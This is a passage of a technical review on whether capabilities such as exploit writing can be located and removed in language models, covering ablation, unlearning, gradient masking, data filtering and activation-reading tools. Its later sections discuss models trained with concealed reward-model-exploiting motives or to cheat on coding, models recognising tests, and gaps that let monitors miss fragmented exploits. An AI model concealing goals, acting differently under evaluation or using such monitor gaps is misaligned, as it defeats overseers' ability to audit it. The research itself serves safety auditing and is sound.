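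A score of zero probably means the damaged model had stopped producing usable answers, because guessing on the four-option general-knowledge test would score about 25%. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores fell to zero even though the model became only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment shows that all four capabilities need these neurons to produce an answer, but it gives little evidence about where the knowledge behind each answer is.

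Switching off keystone neurons impairs every capability, so they have a causal role in each but are specific to none. A researcher who tested only exploit writing would see that capability fail completely and might mistake these neurons for ones specific to exploit writing.

They are also compatible with the separate domains that Han and colleagues found. Ji and colleagues report that keystone activations are strong and vary little between tokens. If a neuron's activation is 50 on both a problem and its near-copy, its attribution score is (50 − 50) × $g$ = 0, however much the model depends on it. Swapping in the activation from the near-copy would also change nothing. The lists for the 46 tasks therefore contain neurons that distinguish a problem from its near-copy and omit parts that the model needs equally for both. Those parts may well be common to every domain.

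### How ablation can mislead

Ablating a component that a model uses may not hurt performance, because other parts can compensate. If two heads can each supply the same signal, ablating either one may have no effect while ablating both ruins performance, and a study that tests one head at a time would miss both. Feldhus and colleagues saw signs of such redundancy in their larger models. When they traced the judging circuit on different halves of the data, they found largely the same components but different connections between them, which they attribute to several equivalent pathways. A developer who restricts a capability by ablation therefore has to check that the remaining components can't still produce it.

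The opposite error comes from activations that the model would never produce on its own. Setting a neuron to zero may disturb every later layer, including ones unrelated to the neuron's usual function. Ji and colleagues tested this by setting keystone neurons to their average activation instead of zero. All four scores still fell to zero, so the choice of zero as the replacement value doesn't explain the collapse. But a constant activation is still unnatural if the model relies on small changes from token to token.

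In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with those from the other version of each problem rather than with zeros. These values occur naturally, but they carry information that favours the wrong answer. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with the same neurons but different replacement values, the size of the effect changed greatly. The table gives the fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

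| Domain | Values from the other version | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Every method still did more damage within a domain than outside it, which supports the claim that the domains are partly separate. But most of the main reported effect came from feeding the model misleading information. When the ablation only removed information, physical reasoning fell by 1.8 to 3.7 points. Interfering with the listed neurons is evidently a good way to disrupt an answer, but the model can mostly do related tasks without them. The smaller drops matter more for restricting a capability, because the goal is to make it unavailable.

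Results also depend on how many neurons researchers include. In the same model, again using values from the other version, the falls in accuracy were:

| Share of neurons altered | Same domain (points) | Other domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

No natural cut-off here separates the neurons for one domain from general-purpose ones. The most important neurons are the most specialised, and each larger set contains more that other domains also need. The lists for different domains also overlap more as the threshold loosens. At a threshold of 5%, two tasks from different domains share about 19% of their listed neurons, compared with 25% for tasks from the same domain. Reporting only the strictest threshold would therefore make the model look much more modular than reporting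 only the loosest. A developer who wanted to seriously damage performance in one domain would have to use the larger sets towards the bottom of the table, where the side effects are large.

Finally, the place where a model uses some information may not be the best place to change it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this with individual facts. They located each fact by corrupting the model's input and finding the layers where restoring the original activations brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights in various layers to replace the fact. How strongly a layer had restored the answer had almost no relation to how well editing that layer worked. The fine-tuning results from Bhandari and colleagues are similar, since training the matrices matched to a skill worked no better than training others nearby. A developer who uses ablation to find neurons for exploit writing therefore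 can't assume that those are the weights to retrain, and has to test what the model can still do after any attempt to remove the capability.

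## Experiments that remove one capability

Removing a capability is a harder test of a mapping than temporary ablation, because the effect has to last. If a distinct part of a model is responsible for exploit writing, deleting that part should end the model's ability to write exploits and leave its other abilities intact. The model should also have to relearn exploit writing almost from scratch. Since a network can learn nearly anything with enough training, the test compares how fast the model relearns the capability with how fast a network that never had it learns it.

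Researchers have tried deleting capabilities after training, confining them to chosen weights during training, and leaving the relevant text out of the training data. Most of these experiments target knowledge of a subject, such as biology, which is easier to define and label than a skill.

### A capability hidden by a fault

A low score after an attempted removal could mean that the capability is gone or that something is blocking it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) give an example of blocking in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths by editing its weights directly, without training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

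It would be natural to think that Astra had found where the model keeps its maths ability, but what it had found was a fault. The unedited model tended to repeat the same few lines of reasoning, and 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the repair. Astra compared activations on looping and productive text to get a "loop direction" $u$, and then edited the patterns that 64 neurons in each of two layers add to the residual stream. If $w$ is one of those patterns, the edit is

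$$w' = w - 6\,(u \cdot w)\,u$$

A neuron that used to add 1 unit along $u$ now adds −5, so it pushes the model away from looping. The edit also tripled the model's score on a test of following instructions. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra couldn't meaningfully improve maths.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the ability was already there. The unedited Qwen model scores 41.0% with its long reasoning mode turned off. This understates what it could do, since with Astra's edit and one of Syed's combined, the model scored 62.2% with reasoning on.

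The location of a successful edit doesn't show where the model does maths either, because successful edits have been in different layers. Astra's edit was in layers 15 and 19. Syed trained 140 weights, most of them in the first three layers, and raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% under a shorter token limit. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra repeat the search three times, and all three edits were in layer 23. One changed 1,023 values and gained 29 points, another changed about a million and gained 5, and the last changed nearly two million and gained 27.

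If a tiny edit can reveal an ability the model already had, a tiny edit can presumably also hide an ability without removing it. Researchers can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether an ability was hidden or removed.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test for unlearning and a method called RMU. The test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Guessing would get 25% right. The usual goal is to lower a model's score to that level while keeping its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

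RMU scrambles the activations at one layer whenever the text is hazardous. In outline, it minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the model being trained, $h_0$ is the activation in the original model, $x_f$ is hazardous text and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction $u$, with $c$ setting their size. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its importance. Training changes only the neuron weights in that layer and the two before it, and the formula does not require information stored in the rest of the network to be removed.

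Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether deleted knowledge is still in a model's weights. They used facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts. They tested it only on the remaining fifth, since retraining could have taught it the others again. If it gets that fifth right, those facts must have been in the weights all along. As a control, they invented random birthdays that were new to the model, retrained it on some and tested it on others. It got at most 31.2% right.

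Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

With Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods on facts learned in pretraining. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 60% and guessing scores 25%, the rate for guessing would be 25/60, or 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

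Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, but retraining still brought back many of the dates. They also note that linear probes do poorly at reading the hazardous knowledge from an RMU model's activations, even though some prompts can still elicit it. Unlearning can therefore stop a monitor from detecting knowledge that the model still has, which is a failure of completeness.

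The difficulty may lie in finding the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and Rousset (2026) planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Leading unlearning methods changed weights imprecisely, and the details could resurface. Even a simple method erased the details durably when it targeted the correct weights. However, planted knowledge may be unusually easy to erase. Deeb and Roger tested three methods on invented birthdays they had added by fine-tuning, and the recovery rate was under 35% for two of them.

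Results have improved since then. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on a filtered set of the WMDP biology questions. With the best combination of techniques it reported, including one that Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, the model's accuracy was 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after retraining. Both figures are close to guessing, and the model scored 64.5% on MMLU. This is good evidence that unlearning can sometimes remove facts rather than hide them. On the cybersecurity questions, though, a model unlearned using RMU with the same 2025 technique rose from 28.0% to 50.5% after retraining.

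*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports slower recovery on WMDP biology. After retraining, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly with a standard method alone and 36% when the paper's own method was added. The retraining data came from the same hazardous set, so some of the gain in both cases could be new learning rather than recovery.

Durably removing one capability can also weaken a model's other capabilities. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods tuned to lower WMDP scores to about 25%. The model scored 41.4% on MMLU after a method designed to resist relearning, and 53.5% after another method.

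These experiments concern facts more than skills. Deeb and Roger had to filter out WMDP's skill-based questions, and they say their test can't cover a capability such as coding, because practice on some coding problems helps with the others. If a model could write exploits again after retraining on half of a set of exploit tasks, nobody could tell whether it had kept the skill all along or learned it from the retraining.

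### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Another approach is to decide in advance where the model will store the knowledge. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, which specifies how every weight should change so that the model predicts that text better. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets an update through, and 0 blocks it.

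Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The training treated three kinds of article differently:

| Article | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that change |
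|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of the others | Set to zero | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining 90% of the others | On | All |

The procedure in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set those weights to zero.

The researchers compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed every article labelled as biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended. Masking harmed the model's other knowledge as much as training with about 5% less compute would.

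They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed. For scale, the original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Leaving out biology | 85 million | 62% |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 67% |
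| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |

The model with masking needed as much text to relearn biology as a model that had never seen an article labelled as biology or a related subject. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much, so it must have kept much of its biology knowledge. Part of the delay for masking may come from its slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this by starting from less-trained filtered models, the later stages of relearning looked like those of the model trained without biology articles.

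Masking also works well when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, all of it would have leaked, because the model would have trained normally on the unlabelled Spanish.

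This is probably because the labelled examples make the reserved weights good at Spanish early in training. Unlabelled Spanish then activates those weights and mostly updates them too. Gradient measurements support this explanation. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The method also made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model's English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data after 80% of its training.

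Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several removable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds a small block of neurons to each layer for every restricted subject. The output of the enlarged layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main block, which is always on, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 according to whether the user may have subject $i$. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a block off worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject, and the removal held up better under retraining than unlearning did. The pattern continued up to 5 billion parameters.

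In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through its training an ordinary model had to get to predict a given kind of story equally well. When they switched off the block for stories about deadlines, the score on those stories was 0.61. A model that had never seen such a story scored 0.65. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline evidently applies to stories in general, so even perfect removal of the topic leaves much of the ability behind.

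The method has also worked on larger models, though for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used it to confine unwanted behaviours to small add-on modules in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

These experiments show that developers can create a mapping by training a model to give biology its own place, with modest drawbacks. They don't show that ordinary training does this. Most of the evidence measures how well a model predicts text on a subject, and predicting papers about cybersecurity is not the same as breaking into a computer. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, let alone to write an exploit.

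### Leaving the data out

The simplest design is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Shilov and colleagues' summary of the results, filtered models resist retraining better than models that learned the material and then went through unlearning.

The main drawback is inaccurate labelling. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A stricter cut-off for flagging would keep more of the harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

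*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reduces the waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gave a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept, and the advantage grew with scale. The paper acknowledges that its classifier selects tokens related to a dangerous subject, when ideally it would select those that improve a dangerous capability. Nobody knows how to identify those reliably, so the filter fails to separate topic from capability, a problem that also affects probes.

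According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The model lacks the facts but keeps the general ability to read and apply them. Whether it has lost the capability depends on which prompts count. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it may not have lost the capability, because a prompt containing the missing facts could be one of the conditions in which it reliably succeeds.

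A model trained on filtered data is a good standard for judging whether knowledge has been removed, but a poor one for judging whether a skill has. Writing exploits, for example, requires facts about particular systems, which a filter can target, but it also requires reading code carefully, which a useful programming model has to learn anyway.

### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. Knowing about a software flaw, for example, can help someone exploit it or patch it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the two uses overlap inside a model because they share much of their vocabulary and technical content. According to the paper, harmful and beneficial requests produce similar activations in the early and middle layers and separate mainly in the later ones.

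Researchers had long assumed that this kind of overlap, which they call entanglement, makes unlearning more harmful to other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this assumption in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. More masking made the activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, leaving the reserved weights in place. The methods used no information about how the model had been trained.

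They compared the damage at the point where each model's error on biology had risen by the same amount. With RMU and one of the other methods, the ordinary model had lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most separated models had. With the remaining method, it had lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the difference was within the margin of error for some comparisons. Masking may have changed the models in ways other than separating their activations, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is fairly strong evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage.

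Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and the environment than in distant subjects. These three fields are closest to biology, and the unlearning methods had no examples from them to protect. Greater separation reduced this damage with two of the methods, but the results for RMU were less clear. A hospital using a model with hazardous biology removed would therefore need to check the model's medical answers specifically, since an average over general knowledge could hide the loss.

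Attack and defence in cybersecurity are also much harder to tell apart than biology and the rest of Wikipedia. GRAM's cybersecurity block was trained on research papers covering the whole subject, so switching it off would presumably hurt people patching flaws as well as people exploiting them. Roland and colleagues address this by leaving the block on for trusted users, which resembles OpenAI's staged access to Astra. A block only for exploit writing would need training data in which someone had already separated exploit writing from the code reading and debugging that defenders do.

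## Turning activations into words, tested on models with known secrets

Unlike probes and SAEs, some newer methods turn activations directly into words, so their descriptions could in principle mention a capability that nobody had thought to list. The descriptions could also be wrong, and researchers usually can't check them because they don't know what the activations contain. The strongest evidence therefore comes from models in which researchers have planted, for example, a secret word or a hidden motive.

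### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to pass an activation through ordinary text. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

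$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ is the description and $R$ is the reconstructor. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and training has two stages.

1. Researchers cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Without this stage, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
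2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions and earns more reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

After the first stage, the NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. The unexplained variance could still contain a capability signal, because the reward depends on how much of the activation a description covers, not on whether the covered part matters to the model's behaviour.

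The formula doesn't require readable text, so the two models could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability after the first stage. They point out that an LLM that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA finds anything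 beyond what is in the text.

Editing a description gives better evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't ask for odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce on the public version of the model.

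This is causal evidence about what a model represents as true about its situation. The paper has no similar experiment on how well a model performs a task.

### An audit with a planted motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues created a model with a hidden objective for other researchers to look for. The version in the NLA study is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training began with invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score an AI model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

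Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models. Finding the chocolate habit alone was not enough. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

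The improvement is large, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. They also didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

The choice of layer mattered too. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious way to tell that the later layer was wrong.

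It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activation. The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model trained on them, so the verbaliser might have added knowledge from its own weights to a vague hint in the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the motive was real either way, but it is a problem for monitoring, because a description should reflect what the model is doing now and not everything stored in its copy's weights.

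### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the model's activations at each one, and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation.

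More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody knows the true rate, so the researchers tested whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards an internal signal for being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering the other way lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven. This is fairly good evidence that the measurement tracks how often the model recognises tests, though not that 26% is the right figure.

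The errors are relevant to capability monitoring. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations, so it did not distinguish the topic of a conversation from the model's view of its own situation. It also missed cases in a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, where the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested.

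Random sampling explains part of this. If a relevant passage takes up 20 of 4,000 tokens, 50 random samples have only about a 22% chance of including any of it:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{4000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.22$$

An exploit written in short fragments could escape notice in the same way. But describing every token takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so a 10,000-token session would need about five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for sessions longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

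Reading more descriptions also means reading more false ones. The NLA for Opus 4.6 often produced made-up details, such as a named source that didn't appear in a passage on Korean history. It was more reliable about broad themes, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, and false claims about what the model is doing internally would be much harder to catch.

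### Asking questions about activations

An NLA writes whatever helps reconstruction, while an activation oracle answers a question that the researcher chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to do this. They insert activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and then ask something like "Is this sentiment positive?" If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the inserted one, the oracle continues from

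$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the oracle's own, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the model under study had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the instruction. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that supplied the activations. This third kind needs no labels, so it can be made from any text.

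Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on four audits with known answers, using models fine-tuned in ways that were absent from the oracles' training. The first set of models gave hints about a secret word, like the models in Rumbelow's experiment. The second set tailored their answers to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. The third set followed secret instructions written in base64, and the fourth had learned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports.

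The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Rumbelow's partitions had recovered the word more often, but the scoring was easier and the original model was available for comparison. The oracle scored 59% against 52% on the secret instructions, and it also beat earlier internal methods at identifying the user's gender.

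Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles were the best method on three of the four audits, counting a tie with an earlier method on the bad-advice models. Both methods scored 2 out of 5 there, which meant they identified the subject of the bad advice. On one of the other three audits, the oracle did worse than the best method that used only the model's outputs, which was to have the model continue a sentence like "The secret is...".

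All of these are hidden facts, instructions or subjects. The base64 audit comes closest to a capability, since the model has to decode the instruction before it can follow it. But the audit tested whether the oracle could recover the instruction, not whether it could tell that the model was decoding anything. The seven classification datasets held back for testing covered content such as news topics and languages.

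One advantage of an oracle for capability-level oversight is that someone can ask it directly whether the model is writing an exploit, but the question can suggest an answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10 points. When they asked an oracle why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A question about sandbagging could easily get an equally confident and useless reply.

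### Words that a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words without needing a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens measures how a small change in an activation would, on average, change the model's later output.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the output is the final residual stream, at the same token or a later one. Averaging these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

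$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt and leave the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

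For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

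The paper's larger claim is that models keep a limited set of reportable concepts, which it calls the J-space, separate from more automatic processing. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active there at once. They account for less than 10% of the variance in activations but matter a great deal for reasoning. The researchers split signals for unspoken reasoning steps into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger part outside did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

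*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The review also distinguishes the J-space from the model's working memory, which the J-space is only meant to approximate.

Researchers have also run two tests of the lens in which the answer was planted. On the model that exploited reward-model biases, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. It showed neither word for a version of the model without the hidden objective. But this test was easier than the one the auditing agents faced, because the researchers knew which words to count.

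The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", which almost never appeared for an ordinary model. Most of this signal was present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating on coding tasks. The words may therefore partly reflect those documents, and they are even weaker evidence of how well the model could cheat.

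### Capabilities that the lens can miss

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes experiments on capabilities. In one, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. The model broke its own lines in the right places, which requires tracking how many characters it has used, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers changed any signal for a count in the forties to one in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

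The model was therefore using a count that the lens didn't show. Conversely, when the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but swapping it for "French" didn't change the language of the continuation. So a word's presence or absence in the lens isn't enough to tell whether the model is using that information for the current task.

The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, apart from those for words the model was about to say, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected. Performance on summarising, translating, solving analogies and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out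 its reasoning, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

These results don't match the division into eight families that Kellogg and colleagues proposed for hospitals. Summarisation and translation appear to depend on the J-space, while information extraction and classification mostly don't. A monitor that used the lens might follow the first two reasonably well but miss much of the other two. The experiment also doesn't separate summarising from translating, because suppressing the same part of the model damaged both.

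Anthropic acknowledges that there is no way yet to tell in advance whether a computation will use the J-space. It lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, but open-ended trivia was among the tasks where performance dropped badly.

It also warns that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens. The same would apply to a well-practised capability, so the lens could be least complete for the attacks a model has practised most. A model that has written thousands of database attacks may produce another while relying on the J-space as little as it does when breaking a line, and the lens could show nothing about attacks. An unfamiliar exploit that takes several steps of reasoning is more likely to appear, either in the lens or in the model's written reasoning.

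The lens has other gaps because of how it is built. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an October refinement called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it showed unspoken reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens. The J++ lens should therefore miss fewer computations because of noise, but it still can't reveal those that never enter the J-space.

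### Sorting descriptions into capabilities

A few examples do show a capability in use. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. As it copied, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". "Nine" is good evidence that the model was calculating, because it is an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. "Arithmetic" is weaker evidence because it could merely reflect the instruction.

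An NLA provided a similar example when Opus 4.6 had to use a coding tool for a sum. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this. The output alone wouldn't have shown when the model did the sum.

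People interpreted these individual cases knowing what the task was, but a monitor would have to turn thousands of descriptions into consistent labels. The grader that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to decide whether a description referred to an evaluation comes closest to testing this. It agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions, but it handled only one category. It was also hard to design, because many descriptions mentioned the format of a test without indicating that the model recognised one. A grader for exploit writing would face the same problem, because a description can mention a security flaw without indicating that the model is writing an exploit.

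NLA descriptions may be particularly prone to this confusion because NLA training begins with summaries of what helps predict the next words, such as grammar, genre and subject. The style of those summaries persists through later training. An NLA that started from descriptions of operations, such as comparing two values or looking for a flaw, might produce descriptions that are easier to sort by capability, but nobody has reported training one.

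Researchers could use existing data to measure how well the sorting works. They could generate descriptions for TACIT's queries, have an LLM assign each description to a class without seeing the query, and compare its accuracy with the probes' accuracy. This would test only whether the descriptions reflect what a request calls for. To test whether they reflect the capability in use, researchers would need pairs of tasks that share code and vocabulary, such as exploiting a flaw and repairing it. They should also include a text baseline, such as another LLM that reads the original text.

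## Activation monitors in deployed systems

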